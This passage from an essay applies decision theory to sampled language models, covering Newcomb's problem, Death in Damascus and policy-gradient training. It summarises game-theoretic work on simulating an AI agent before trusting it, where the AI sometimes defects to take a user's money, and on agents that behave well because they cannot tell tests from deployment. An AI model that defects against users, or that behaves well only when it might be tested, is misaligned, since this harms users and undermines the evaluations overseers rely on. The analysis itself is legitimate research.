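| Bets on the likelier action | 1 if *p* ≥ ½, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | $1,000,500 | $1,000,200 | 0.80 |
| Majority of three copies | 3*p*² − 2*p*³ | 0.999833 | $1,000,000.08 | $896,200 | 0.74 |
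| Noisy policy reader, α = 0.9 | 0.8*p* + 0.1 | 1 | $900,000 | $740,200 | 0.64 |

### Simulating an AI before trusting it

Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule and has no stake in the outcome, whereas a person deciding whether to trust an AI agent with money has a great deal to lose and can choose how to respond to a forecast. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses such a choice when a simulation reveals the agent's actual move, as knowing the sampling seed would for a language model.

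In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings that she could let a company's AI manage. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and the company split equally. If the company has instructed it to defect, it takes the whole $150,000. Without a way to check, Alice keeps her money in the bank. But suppose she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out what it will do.

Alice won't always pay to simulate the AI, because if it were certain to cooperate, she could trust it and save the fee. In the equilibrium where simulation helps, the AI defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates it five times out of six. She has no reason to change, since simulating costs $7,000 and has a 7% chance of saving her $100,000. The company has no reason to change either, because defecting earns it $150,000 one time in six, an average of $25,000, the same as it gets from cooperating. Compared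 with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. The equilibrium with no deal still exists.

### Learning the probabilities instead of the move

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI with a source of randomness that a player simulating the AI can't predict. In that case, the simulating player learns the AI's mixed strategy but not its next move.

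Suppose Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors against Alice, and the robot chooses each move with probability one third. Alice wins every game if she can foresee the robot's move, but gains nothing from learning only its probabilities. If Bob instead picks at random from three robots, each of which always makes the same move, learning the chosen robot's probabilities is enough for her to win. The probabilities therefore help Alice only if the random choice happens before she examines the robot. By the same reasoning, a language model supplied with a fixed seed would be like one of the three predictable robots, while a model that gets its seed at the moment of use would be like the robot that randomizes.

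In the paper's trust game, Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000. She can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot first. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first. The basic game doesn't have the partial-trust option.

| | Full trust | Partial trust | Walk out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Robot defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

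Suppose that Bob sends a robot that always cooperates. He would be tempted to replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still lend to it after seeing its probabilities. The same temptation applies at 98%, and so on down. If the robot cooperates with probability *c*, Alice gains from lending as long as

20*c* − 100(1 − *c*) ≥ 0, so *c* ≥ 100/120 ≈ 83.3%

To recover the simulation fee as well, she would need *c* to be at least 102/120, or 85%. But she has already paid the fee by the time she sees the robot's probabilities, so Bob can lower *c* to 83.3%. At that rate his average profit from a loan is $33,300, compared with $20,000 from full cooperation.

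But Alice now only breaks even on the loan and loses $2,000 by simulating. She has no reason to simulate, and without simulation Bob has no reason to send a robot that ever cooperates. The only equilibrium is for Alice to walk out. Bob can't use this trick when simulation reveals the actual move, because Alice would then catch the 1% of cases where the robot was about to defect.

A robot that cooperates with probability 0.8, as in the running example, would be just below the threshold. If Alice learned only that probability, she would refuse every loan, since lending would cost her $4,000 on average. If she could foresee each move, she would lend in the 80% of cases where the robot would cooperate, and would average $16,000 before the fee.

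### When partial trust helps

Adding a safer option changes the result. Alice might, for example, use a more secure bank in a place with higher taxes, which would reduce both the profits and the amount the robot could steal. The robot can't tell whether she trusts it fully or partially. She now prefers full trust to partial trust only if

20*c* − 100(1 − *c*) ≥ 10*c* − 25(1 − *c*)

This simplifies to 10*c* ≥ 75(1 − *c*), so *c* must be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. (The paper prints a different fraction by mistake, next to a figure of 88.3%.) If Bob's robot cooperates less often than that, Alice switches to partial trust, and Bob's average profit falls from about $29,400 to about $11,800. So he has a reason not to go below 88.2%, where Alice still makes an average profit of about $5,900 before the fee.

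In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot but sometimes sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes offers partial trust without checking. With a fee of $2,000, the payoffs imply that Bob sends the defecting robot 8% of the time and Alice simulates about 31% of the time. On average, she earns about $3,400 and he earns about $17,200. Both would get nothing if she walked out.

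Kovařík and colleagues extend these examples to several classes of game. For each class, they ask whether simulation, if it takes few enough resources, creates an equilibrium better for both players than any equilibrium without it.

Simulation that reveals the actual move can make both players better off in every generalised trust game, meaning any game where both would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could bind itself to a definite action. Simulation that reveals only the probabilities doesn't always do so, and it fails in the basic trust game. It never makes both players better off if the simulated player sees the other's move before acting. For example, if the robot could recognise partial trust, Bob could have it defect whenever Alice chose that option, which would leave her with the basic game again.

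Learning the probabilities does help in a broad class of games with several levels of trust. One condition is that some lower level of trust offers a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust, as partial trust does here by risking 25 to gain 10 instead of 100 to gain 20. Another is that the simulated player benefits enough from full trust. It can also help when the players must trust each other and agree on a joint project, if they prefer different projects and the simulated player would do badly without trust. For games in general, deciding whether this kind of simulation would help is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and there may not be one.

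Predicting the actual move isn't always better for the players, either. Suppose Bob must keep his profits in an account protected by a randomly generated password. If Alice could predict every random choice, she could predict the password and steal the money, so Bob would refuse to deal with her. If she could learn only the probabilities, the password would be safe. The researchers use this idea to construct games in which learning the probabilities makes both players better off but predicting the move does not.

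### Testing with several draws

Someone testing a real language model usually has some earlier draws from it, rather than its exact probabilities or its next draw. Kovařík and colleagues leave this case for future work. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models it with a simulator that runs an agent up to *n* times and deploys it only if it never misbehaves. The agent can't tell a simulation from deployment. The tests help screen out bad agents, and they give even an agent that would prefer to misbehave a reason to behave well most of the time.

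The basic trust game gives an idea of how strong that effect can be. Suppose Alice always runs Bob's robot *n* times and lends only if it cooperates every time. The robot passes with probability *c*^*n*, and a loan is then worth 20*c* + 100(1 − *c*) to Bob, so his expected profit in thousands of dollars is

*c*^*n* × (100 − 80*c*)

This is highest at *c* = 1.25*n*/(*n* + 1), or at *c* = 1 if that expression exceeds 1. Bob's best robot cooperates 62.5% of the time with one test, 83.3% with two, 93.75% with three, and 100% with four or more.

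Bob's robot is therefore more cooperative when Alice sees four draws than when she knows its exact probabilities, even though the draws give her less information. The difference comes from her lending rule. When she knows the probabilities, she lends whenever it is profitable, and Bob takes advantage of that. When she sees four draws, she refuses the loan if even one is a defection. If she could likewise commit to lending only at *c* = 1 when she knows the probabilities, Bob would have to send a fully cooperative robot then too.

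## What evidential and causal theory say about the probability and about the draw

The best values of *p* in the table of predictors maximise average winnings. EDT and CDT, however, compare an agent's options, and it isn't obvious whether a sampled model is choosing a value of *p* or choosing between one box and two on this occasion. These choices are equivalent for an agent that never randomises, but for a sampled model EDT can make opposite recommendations about *p* and the action.

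### When the option is *p*

Suppose an agent could set *p* directly, and the predictor fills the box according to one fresh draw. Under EDT, choosing a value of *p* is evidence that the box is full with probability *p*. The expected value of that choice is therefore the average payoff calculated earlier for this predictor, which is highest at *p* = 1.

CDT treats the contents of the box as fixed, whatever the setting, so the best setting under CDT is *p* = 0. Neal notes that this predictor preserves the point of Newcomb's problem because the two theories still disagree. In the running example, where *p* = 0.8, the expected loss from not choosing the best setting is $199,800 under EDT and $800 under CDT.

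### When the option is the action

Now suppose that *p* is already 0.8, the agent knows this, and it has to choose between one box and two. The predictor's fresh draw fills the box with probability 0.8 whatever this run does, so EDT's calculation is

- one box: 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000
- two boxes: 0.8 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $801,000

EDT now agrees with CDT that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more at any known *p*. This is awkward for an agent that follows EDT's advice about the dial and sets it to, say, 0.999. Once the agent knows the setting, it is almost sure that the box is full, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

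If the predictor knows the seed, the action is conclusive evidence about the box again. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, even if the agent knows that *p* is 0.8.

| Option | Predictor | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value of *p* | Uses a fresh draw | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0 |
| A value of *p* | Knows the seed | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0 |
| An action, with *p* known | Uses a fresh draw | Two boxes | Two boxes |
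| An action, with *p* known | Knows the seed | One box | Two boxes |

The online post *Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT* proves a general version of the agreement in the third row. EDT and CDT differ only when an action is evidence about its own causes, because EDT counts that evidence and CDT ignores it. If the agent knows the probabilities from which its action comes, and nothing else influences the action, then the action provides no such evidence. The proof assumes that anything else correlated with the agent's random numbers was caused by them. A predictor that has copied the seed violates this assumption, so the theories disagree in the fourth row. The post also notes that the result fails when the agent chooses among probability distributions, as in the first two rows.

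When a run reasons before acting, the text it has written so far is also evidence. Suppose the reasoning has raised the chance that the run takes one box from 0.8 to 0.95. If the predictor used a fresh draw, the box is still full with probability 0.8, because the copy wrote its own reasoning. But a copy with the same seed would have written the same words, so in that case the probability of a full box rises to 0.95.

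### What changes when an agent learns its *p*

In Neal's imagined population, half the agents have *p* = 0.8 and half have *p* = 0.2, and the predictor fills the box only for the first group. If an agent that doesn't know its group takes one box, the probability that it belongs to the first group rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and if it takes both, that probability falls to 0.2. Under EDT, taking one box is therefore worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000.

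If the agent learns that its *p* is 0.8, it knows the box is full, and the values become $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for two. If it learns that its *p* is 0.2, it knows the box is empty, and the values become $0 and $1,000. EDT favours two boxes in both cases, though it favoured one box before the agent learned its *p*.

An agent that knows its *p* cannot meet Neal's condition that the predictor's accuracy must hold given each action and everything else the agent knows. It can meet a weaker condition that Neal also considers, which requires only that the agent's overall probability of a correct forecast stays the same.

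An evidential agent could thus take one box while knowing that learning its *p* would make it prefer two, whichever of the two possible values it learned. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) argues against standard EDT on the grounds that foreseeable regret is a sign of irrationality.

Some evidentialists have instead used self-knowledge to defend their theory. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) illustrates the idea with an agent who feels a tickle in one finger whenever the million is in the box. Once the agent has checked for the tickle, its choice provides no further evidence about the million, and EDT recommends taking two boxes. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that a rational agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires has the same effect, because the predictor's evidence must concern something that influences the choice, and in a rational agent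 that influence works through beliefs and desires.

Brian Skyrms objected that an agent might never reach this state by deliberating. In Skyrms's model, the evidential link between action and box disappears only as the agent becomes certain what it will do. An agent can therefore get stuck when it is almost certain that it will take one box. Huttegger replies that the agent has no reason to stop examining itself while its action is still evidence about the box. If the agent continues, the link disappears and the agent settles on two boxes. Huttegger limits the claim to agents who expect to be fully effective, so the two theories can still conflict for other agents.

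A language model may be unable to learn *p* by introspection. If it reasons before answering, any estimate of *p* it writes down appears in only one of the many texts it might write. A record of its past answers would be more useful, though a short record would leave some uncertainty.

### An agent unsure of its own *p*

Two draws with different seeds are independent once *p* is fixed, but for an agent unsure of *p*, one draw is evidence about the other. Neal calculates the effect for two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. Each can cooperate by leaving a $1,000,000 payment to the other in place, or defect by replacing it with $1,000 for herself. Sue's choice affects Alice's payoff in the same way that the predictor's forecast affects the agent's payoff in Newcomb's problem.

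Alice believes that people like her and Sue cooperate at some rate, which she doesn't know. Neal describes her uncertainty with a Beta(*a*, *a*) distribution, which roughly represents what she would know after seeing *a* people cooperate and *a* defect. The expected rate is one half. If Alice cooperates, her own choice counts as one more observation, and the expected rate becomes

(*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1) = 1/2 + 1/(4*a* + 2)

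If she defects, the expected rate falls by the same amount. So under EDT, cooperating gains her 2/(4*a* + 2) × $1,000,000 on average and costs her $1,000. It is the better choice if 1/(4*a* + 2) is greater than 0.0005, that is, if *a* is below about 500.

Neal applies this to two people from the same population, but it fits two draws on an identical prompt even better, because both draws have the same *p*. If *a* = 1, every value of *p* is equally likely, and one cooperative draw raises the expected probability that the other will cooperate from 1/2 to 2/3. If *a* = 50, the rise is only half a percentage point, but cooperating still gains about $9,900 for a cost of $1,000.

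The same method works when the expected *p* isn't one half. With a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, the expected *p* after a one-box draw exceeds the expected *p* after a two-box draw by

(*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) − *a*/(*a* + *b* + 1) = 1/(*a* + *b* + 1)

Suppose a model faces the fresh-draw predictor, and its evidence about *p* is equivalent to the ten draws in the running example. Then *a* is 8, *b* is 2 and the difference is 1/11. Taking one box gains about $90,900 in expectation from the opaque box and gives up $1,000, so EDT recommends it. After 800 one-box draws and 200 two-box draws, the difference is 1/1,001. The expected gain from taking one box is then only $999, a dollar less than the $1,000 given up, so EDT recommends taking both.

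The network and its *p* could be the same in both cases. EDT's advice changes because a longer record leaves less uncertainty about *p*. When the expected *p* is 0.8, EDT recommends taking one box only if the standard deviation of the model's uncertainty about *p* is more than about 1.3 percentage points.

Neal also quotes a reply by the philosopher Arif Ahmed to the argument from self-knowledge. Suppose Alice and her partner deliberate by the same chancy process. Ahmed argues that even if Alice knows her beliefs, desires and inclinations partway through, she can't know where the process will lead until she decides, so her decision is still evidence about her partner's. This is right if they also share the chance events, as two runs with the same seed would. With independent seeds, the runs share only *p*, so an agent that already knows *p* learns nothing about the other run from its own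 decision.

### A run that might be the copy

These calculations assume the agent knows that its current run is the one that will be paid. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent, the copy faces the same apparent choice and may be unable to tell that it is a copy.

Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half and assumes that a copy would want the real participant to do well. If this run is the real participant, taking one box loses $1,000. If it is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. Under CDT, the expected gain from taking one box is therefore

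½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

So CDT recommends one box here, as does evidential theory for an agent that knows its *p*. The agreement on two boxes in the table's third row therefore depends on the run being sure that it isn't the copy. The predictor could avoid this by computing *p* from the network's scores and using its own random device. The box would be full just as often, but no copy would face the choice, so CDT would recommend two boxes.

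Neal does the same calculation for a predictor that follows the majority of three copies. The chance of being the real participant is then 1/4. A copy's choice matters only if the other two copies disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The expected gain from taking one box is

¾ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

This is zero at *p* = 0.999833, which also gave the highest average payoff against this predictor. Each run would do better to take both boxes above that value and one box just below it. CDT applied to single actions therefore supports the best policy here. However, Neal develops the argument for simulated people and leaves open whether the right choice for an AI is the same.

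### Two doors

In Newcomb's problem, at least, each action has its defenders. There are also problems in which no definite action can be right for every run. Suppose two runs of a model receive an identical prompt, can't communicate, and win a prize only if they choose different doors. Let *p* now be the probability of choosing the left door. If the runs use independent random numbers, they succeed when one goes left and the other goes right, which happens with probability

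*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The success rate is 0.32 at *p* = 0.8 and peaks at 0.5 when *p* = 0.5. Under perfectly repeatable greedy decoding, *p* is 0 or 1 and the runs always fail. For a model with *p* = 0.8 that answers in a single token, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers *p* to 0.67 and raises the success rate to 0.44 without changing the network's scores.

A run that expects the other to do exactly what it does expects to fail whichever door it chooses. Under CDT, a run that thinks the other will go left with probability 0.8 should go right, but if both runs reason this way, they both go right and collide. At *p* = ½, each door gives an even chance of success, so neither run has a reason to change. Some values of *p* are clearly better than others, but it makes little sense to call either run's choice of door correct or mistaken.

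The success rate is the same whether or not the runs randomise deliberately. Suppose each run's reasoning leads it to go left with some probability *r*, which may differ from run to run. If *p* is the average of *r* over all runs, two independent runs still succeed with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A model whose runs all toss a fair coin and a model with half its runs firmly choosing left and half firmly choosing right would therefore succeed equally often.

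The limit of one half applies only if the runs have identical prompts and independent random numbers. If the prompts were labelled "run 1" and "run 2", the runs could succeed every time. Two repeatable runs with the same prompt and seed would always choose the same door and fail, even at *p* = ½. An engineer could also give one run a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and the other 1 − *u*, and have each choose left if its number is below ½. The runs would choose different doors every time unless *u* was exactly ½, although each still has *p* = ½. So the result depends on how the sampler's random numbers are related, as well as on *p*.

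Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, discusses a similar problem devised by Reed Richter. Two partners each choose option 1 or option 2, and each expects the other to make the same choice. Both receive 100 units if their choices differ, 10 if both choose option 1, and −1,000 if both choose option 2.

Richter argued that the sensible choice is option 1, which EDT recommends. CDT can't settle on it, because an agent who expects the partner to choose option 1 would do better with option 2. Harper's answer is to randomise. If both partners choose option 1 with probability *x*, the two options are equally good when

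10*x* + 100(1 − *x*) = 100*x* − 1,000(1 − *x*), so *x* = 1,100/1,190 ≈ 0.9244

This mixture earns each partner 16.8 units on average, compared with 10 if both choose option 1. The best possible rate of choosing option 2 in this problem is 7.56%, as long as the two partners' random numbers are independent. An observer who saw a model choose option 2 in 8% of draws could mistake those draws for errors.

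### Death in Damascus

Harper developed this approach for a problem called Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and Harper published in 1978. You can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city you will be in and is waiting there, and you die if you choose that city. His predictions are extremely reliable, but your choice can't affect where he is now.

If you decide to stay, you have reason to think that Death is in Damascus, so CDT favours going to Aleppo. If you decide to go, CDT favours staying. Neither choice is *ratifiable*, meaning that neither still looks best once you assume you will make it. Under EDT, the two cities are equally bad. If you had a small reason to prefer Damascus, such as a chance to see your mother, EDT would recommend staying, but CDT would still recommend leaving once you had decided to stay.

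Harper assumes that Death can predict which mixed strategy you adopt but not the result of your chance device. If dying is worth −100 and surviving 0, staying in Damascus with probability one half has an expected value of −50 wherever Death is. If you stay with any higher probability, Death will wait there, and you are more likely than not to meet him. The even mixture is ratifiable because, if you expect to use it and think Death is equally likely to be in either city, going to either city has no higher expected value than the mixture.

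An agent could reach this mixture just by thinking. If its probability of staying is 0.6, Aleppo looks safer, so it lowers that probability until it reaches one half. Harper describes such an agent as having "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". A language model that gives the two cities equal scores is in much the same state, because the sampler then picks one at random.

Arntzenius also recommends deliberating until the probabilities are stable, but tentatively interprets them as the agent's beliefs about what it will do. An agent with an adjustable random device would face a different decision problem, in which the acts are the device's possible settings. Arntzenius thinks we are hardly ever in that position, since people have no such device in their brains. A model with a random-number tool has one, so the settings are among its options. For a model without the tool, the stable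 probability may be only a forecast of its own action.

Some causal theorists dispute this use of mixtures. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that in many similar cases the proposal relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utility. Plommer tentatively prefers an alternative by the philosopher James Joyce.

### Paying for a coin

In a 2014 paper, Ahmed added a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a coin that Death can't predict and let the result decide where you go. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out the argument with survival worth 10 units and death worth 0. Let *d* be your probability that Death is in Damascus. According to CDT, the three options are worth

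- staying in Damascus: 10(1 − *d*)
- going to Aleppo: 10*d*
- paying for the coin: 5 minus the fee

Under CDT, the values of going to the two cities always add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more. CDT therefore never recommends paying for the coin, however small the fee. Under EDT, going directly to either city is worth almost nothing, while the coin is worth nearly 5. Ahmed concludes that CDT is wrong.

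Lu replies that the story needs an explanation of how Death can predict everything about you except the coin. After considering several, Lu finds the intuition in favour of paying much weaker.

A blog post with the same title as Ahmed's paper, *Dicing with death*, discusses what else Death can predict. If a causal agent ends up exactly undecided and something other than reasoning breaks the tie, the agent's prospects depend on whether Death can predict how the tie will break. The table gives the average payoff for each theory, assuming that CDT ends in indecision.

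| What Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT has the advantage only in the third row. The post argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision there. An undecided agent would be certain to die, so choosing either city or the coin would look better than remaining undecided. But once the agent is sure of making any of those choices, some alternative looks better, so CDT has no stable recommendation. The post suggests that causal theorists could still rank the unstable options, in which case paying for the coin comes out best.

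For a language model, the sampler could break the tie, and a random-number tool that charges a fee could serve as the coin. If Death knows only the model's probabilities, giving the two cities equal scores protects the model as well as the coin would, without the fee. If Death knows the sampler's seed but can't foresee the tool's output, the third row applies, and the model has a much better reason to pay for the tool.

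### Theories that choose policies

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) proposes functional decision theory (FDT), a logical decision theory in which the agent chooses the output of its decision function. A later version of the paper explains that every implementation of the same mathematical function must give the same result, even in a hypothetical case where that result differs from the actual one.

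To apply FDT to a sampled model, we have to decide what the function is. If it is the network's calculation of the probabilities, its output is *p*, and both the real run and the predictor's copy use that value. FDT would then recommend *p* = 1 against a predictor who uses a fresh draw, and *p* = ½ in the two-door problem with independent seeds.

We could instead include the sampler in the function, with the seed as an input. The agent then chooses a rule that assigns an action to every possible seed, and *p* is the share of seeds for which it takes one box. The recommendations for the fresh-draw predictor and the two doors stay the same. This version also covers a predictor who knows the seed, against whom the best rule is to take one box for every seed.

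The result is different if the function is only this run's calculation with its particular seed. A copy with another seed doesn't perform that calculation, so its choice doesn't depend on this run's output. FDT would then recommend taking both boxes against a fresh draw if the run knows that it isn't the copy. FDT requires implementations of the same function to agree, but that doesn't settle whether two runs with different seeds implement the same function.

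An agent using an updateless decision theory chooses the policy that looks best before it receives any observations, and then follows it. If randomising is allowed, the policy can include a value of *p*. Unlike Zollman's father, who might toss a coin again after seeing the result, an updateless agent has no reason to, because its policy already covers what to do next. *Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT* suggests updateless reasoning as one way to handle Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, since agents that know their own probabilities would otherwise take two boxes or defect.

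These theories can identify the best *p*, but a single run of a language model may be unable to produce it. A run can decide to take one box, or use a tool to randomise with a probability it has chosen. But its decision doesn't change the network, and another run on the same prompt may reason differently. In the two-door problem, one run might work out that it should toss a fair coin, and do so. If the other run always goes left, the pair still succeeds half the time. But if the runs vary, and on average go left with probability 0.8, the success rate over many pairs is 0.32, even if some of the runs reasoned correctly.

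## What training adjusts: rewards for draws, changes to probabilities

Training can change the network's *p*, but a single run can't. In reinforcement learning, software scores individual draws and uses the scores to alter the network. The altered network has different action distributions, sometimes even on prompts that weren't used in training.

### How a reward changes a probability

Developers often train reasoning models with policy-gradient methods, which repeat four steps:

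1. Run the model several times on a prompt, with different random numbers.
2. Give each draw a score, called its reward.
3. Calculate how a small change to each of the network's weights would affect the log of each draw's probability.
4. Adjust the weights to make each draw more likely in proportion to its reward, or less likely if the reward is negative.

The software then discards the draws and collects new ones from the altered network.

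In the single-token version of the running example, *p* depends only on the gap between the scores for "one" and "two". Suppose training can adjust that gap directly. At *T* = 1, raising the gap slightly changes the log probability of "one" at a rate of 1 − *p*, and that of "two" at a rate of −*p*. With *p* = 0.8 and a reward of 1, a one-box draw therefore adds 0.2 to the gap and a two-box draw subtracts 0.8, both multiplied by a small step size. The average change is proportional to

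*p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for one box − average reward for two boxes)

If both actions earn the same reward, four small increases cancel one large decrease. Subtracting a fixed amount from every reward therefore doesn't affect the average change. Many methods subtract the group's average reward to reduce noise.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*), which earlier measured the randomness in a choice, also limits how fast training can change that choice. If every draw takes one box, training has no two-box draws to reinforce, however well they would have scored.

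When the model reasons before acting, the log probability of a run is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. So a reward makes every token in the run more likely, including those in any argument the model wrote.

### Two draws in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two draws from one model, made with separate seeds, play a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the payoff to the draw named on the left.

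| | Other draw cooperates | Other draw defects |
|---|---|---|
| Draw cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Draw defects | 5 | 1 |

If *c* is the model's probability of cooperating, the average payoff is

3*c*² + 5*c*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *c*)² = 1 + 3*c* − *c*²

The average payoff rises with *c* until *c* = 1, where both draws earn 3. But a cooperating draw earns 3*c* on average, while a defecting draw earns 5*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 + 4*c*, which is 1 + *c* more. At *c* = 0.8, cooperating earns 2.4 and defecting earns 4.2. If training credits each draw only with its own payoff, it lowers *c*. The average payoff then falls from 2.76 towards 1, even though every step makes the draws that scored better more likely.

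Raising *c* would change a draw's expected payoff in two ways. The draw itself would cooperate more often, which lowers its payoff by *c* + 1 per unit of *c*. The other draw would also cooperate more often, which raises that payoff by 3*c* + 4(1 − *c*) = 4 − *c* per unit. The net effect is 3 − 2*c*, which is always positive. The usual method leaves out the gain because it compares draws that all face the same *c*, so it treats the other draw's behaviour as fixed, as CDT does.

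With joint reward, each draw's reward is the pair's total payoff. Cooperating then scores 6*c* + 5(1 − *c*) = 5 + *c*, and defecting scores 5*c* + 2(1 − *c*) = 2 + 3*c*. Cooperating scores 3 − 2*c* more, so training raises *c*. The method still does not account for both draws coming from the same network. It reaches the right answer because each draw's reward now includes the benefit its cooperation gives its partner, which in a symmetric game equals the benefit it gets from its partner's cooperation.

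### Newcomb's problem as a training task

The same calculation applies to a Newcomb predictor that bases its prediction on a fresh draw. At any probability *p* of one-boxing, two-box draws earn $1,000 more on average, so training lowers *p*, which lowers the average payoff. Commenters on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* discuss a simplified version with a reward of 10*p* − *x*, where *x* is 1 for one box and 0 for two. All the runs in a group share the same *p*, so their rewards differ only by the 1 point subtracted for one-boxing.

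If the predictor knows the seed, only one-box draws win the million, so the same training method raises *p*. Against both this predictor and a fresh-draw one, policy-gradient training favours the action that EDT recommends to an agent who knows its own *p*, which isn't always CDT's choice. This may explain why one commenter argued that a common training method produces EDT agents who know too much about themselves to take one box, while another said it produces CDT agents. Training against a fresh-draw predictor can't distinguish these descriptions, but training against one who knows the seed could.

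Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that unmodified learning algorithms reached the solution with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem. That result fits this account if the experiment's predictor forecast the action itself.

The commenters also consider adding random noise to the network's weights, so that *p* differs between runs. If the predictor's copy has the same altered weights, a one-box draw is evidence of a higher *p* and a fuller box. With an average *p* of 0.8, one-box draws earn more on average than two-box draws if *p*'s standard deviation across the altered networks exceeds about 1.3 percentage points. This is the same threshold as EDT's for an agent unsure of its own *p*. Evolution strategies, a family of training methods, credit the altered weights rather than the action. They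 should raise *p* on average here, because networks with a higher *p* earn more.

### Where a learner can settle

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) analyse value-based learners, which estimate the average reward for each action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. In the paper's environments, rewards can depend on the learner's probability of choosing each action as well as on the action it takes. Bell and colleagues treat the probabilities as the learner's decision and the sampled action as its act.

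Suppose such a learner's probabilities settle, its estimates become accurate, and it eventually takes only the actions it estimates to be best. Bell and colleagues prove that the probabilities it settles on must then be ratifiable, meaning that every action it still takes has the highest expected reward given those probabilities. If some other action were better, the learner would estimate a higher reward for it, and the probabilities would move again.

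In their version of Newcomb's problem, one box always holds 5, and a predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with probability *p*, the policy's probability of taking only that box. The average reward is 5 + 5*p*, so always taking one box is best and earns 10. But if the predictor's probability is held fixed, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take both, which earns 5. A learner that stops exploring too early can still settle on one box, because it may never learn that taking both would score better.

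Some of their examples have only mixed ratifiable policies. In Death in Damascus, the agent must choose each city with probability 1/2. In an asymmetric version, where meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5 of a possible 10, it must go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. These mixtures also earn the highest average reward. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate can't settle on either mixture, so its probabilities never converge.

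A softmax learner can do better. It uses the same formula as a language model's sampler, with reward estimates in place of scores, and gradually lowers the temperature, *T*. To keep the odds at 2 to 1, the gap between its estimates must equal *T* × ln 2, so the gap must shrink as *T* falls. In simulations, softmax learners reliably found the asymmetric mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which an even mixture is the only ratifiable policy and a softmax learner almost surely never settles on it, because learning moves the probabilities away from it.

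The theorem doesn't cover policy-gradient methods, which the paper leaves to future work. But the formula for the average change gives a similar condition in the two-action case. The change is zero only if *p* is 0 or 1, or if both actions have the same average reward. A model can therefore stay at *p* = 0.8 under continued training only if the average rewards are equal.

Later theory makes a similar distinction, between stable and optimal policies. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study environments that change in response to the policy in use. They show that, under certain assumptions, repeated retraining reaches a stable policy if the objective includes a term that smooths the solution. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) defines a stable policy as one that no other policy would beat in the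 environment the stable policy produces. An optimal policy earns the most once the environment has responded to it, and may not be stable. Against a fresh-draw predictor, taking two boxes is stable and taking one is optimal. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier methods as designed to find only stable policies, and presents work toward an algorithm that finds the optimal one. Another approach is to evaluate whole policies, as Aryal and colleagues do with their one-boxing agent.

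The timing of the random choice also matters. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a learner that draws a whole policy at the start of each episode, and assumes that the environment responds to that policy rather than to the mixture it came from. Under this assumption, a learner that picked "always one box" 80% of the time and "always two boxes" otherwise would face a predictor who knew which it had picked, so one-boxing would score better.

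### Training Kimi K2.6 against itself

The Kimi note tests whether rewarding defection also changes what a model says about decision theory. The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another instance of Kimi with the same weights and prompt. In one, two market stalls either hold their prices or slash them. In another, the model writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. The prompts avoided terms such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

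Each player earned 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator lost 1 point and the defector gained 2 points in some prompts and 10 in others. At each training step, the model answered every prompt 16 times. The software scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then subtracted the average score of all 16.

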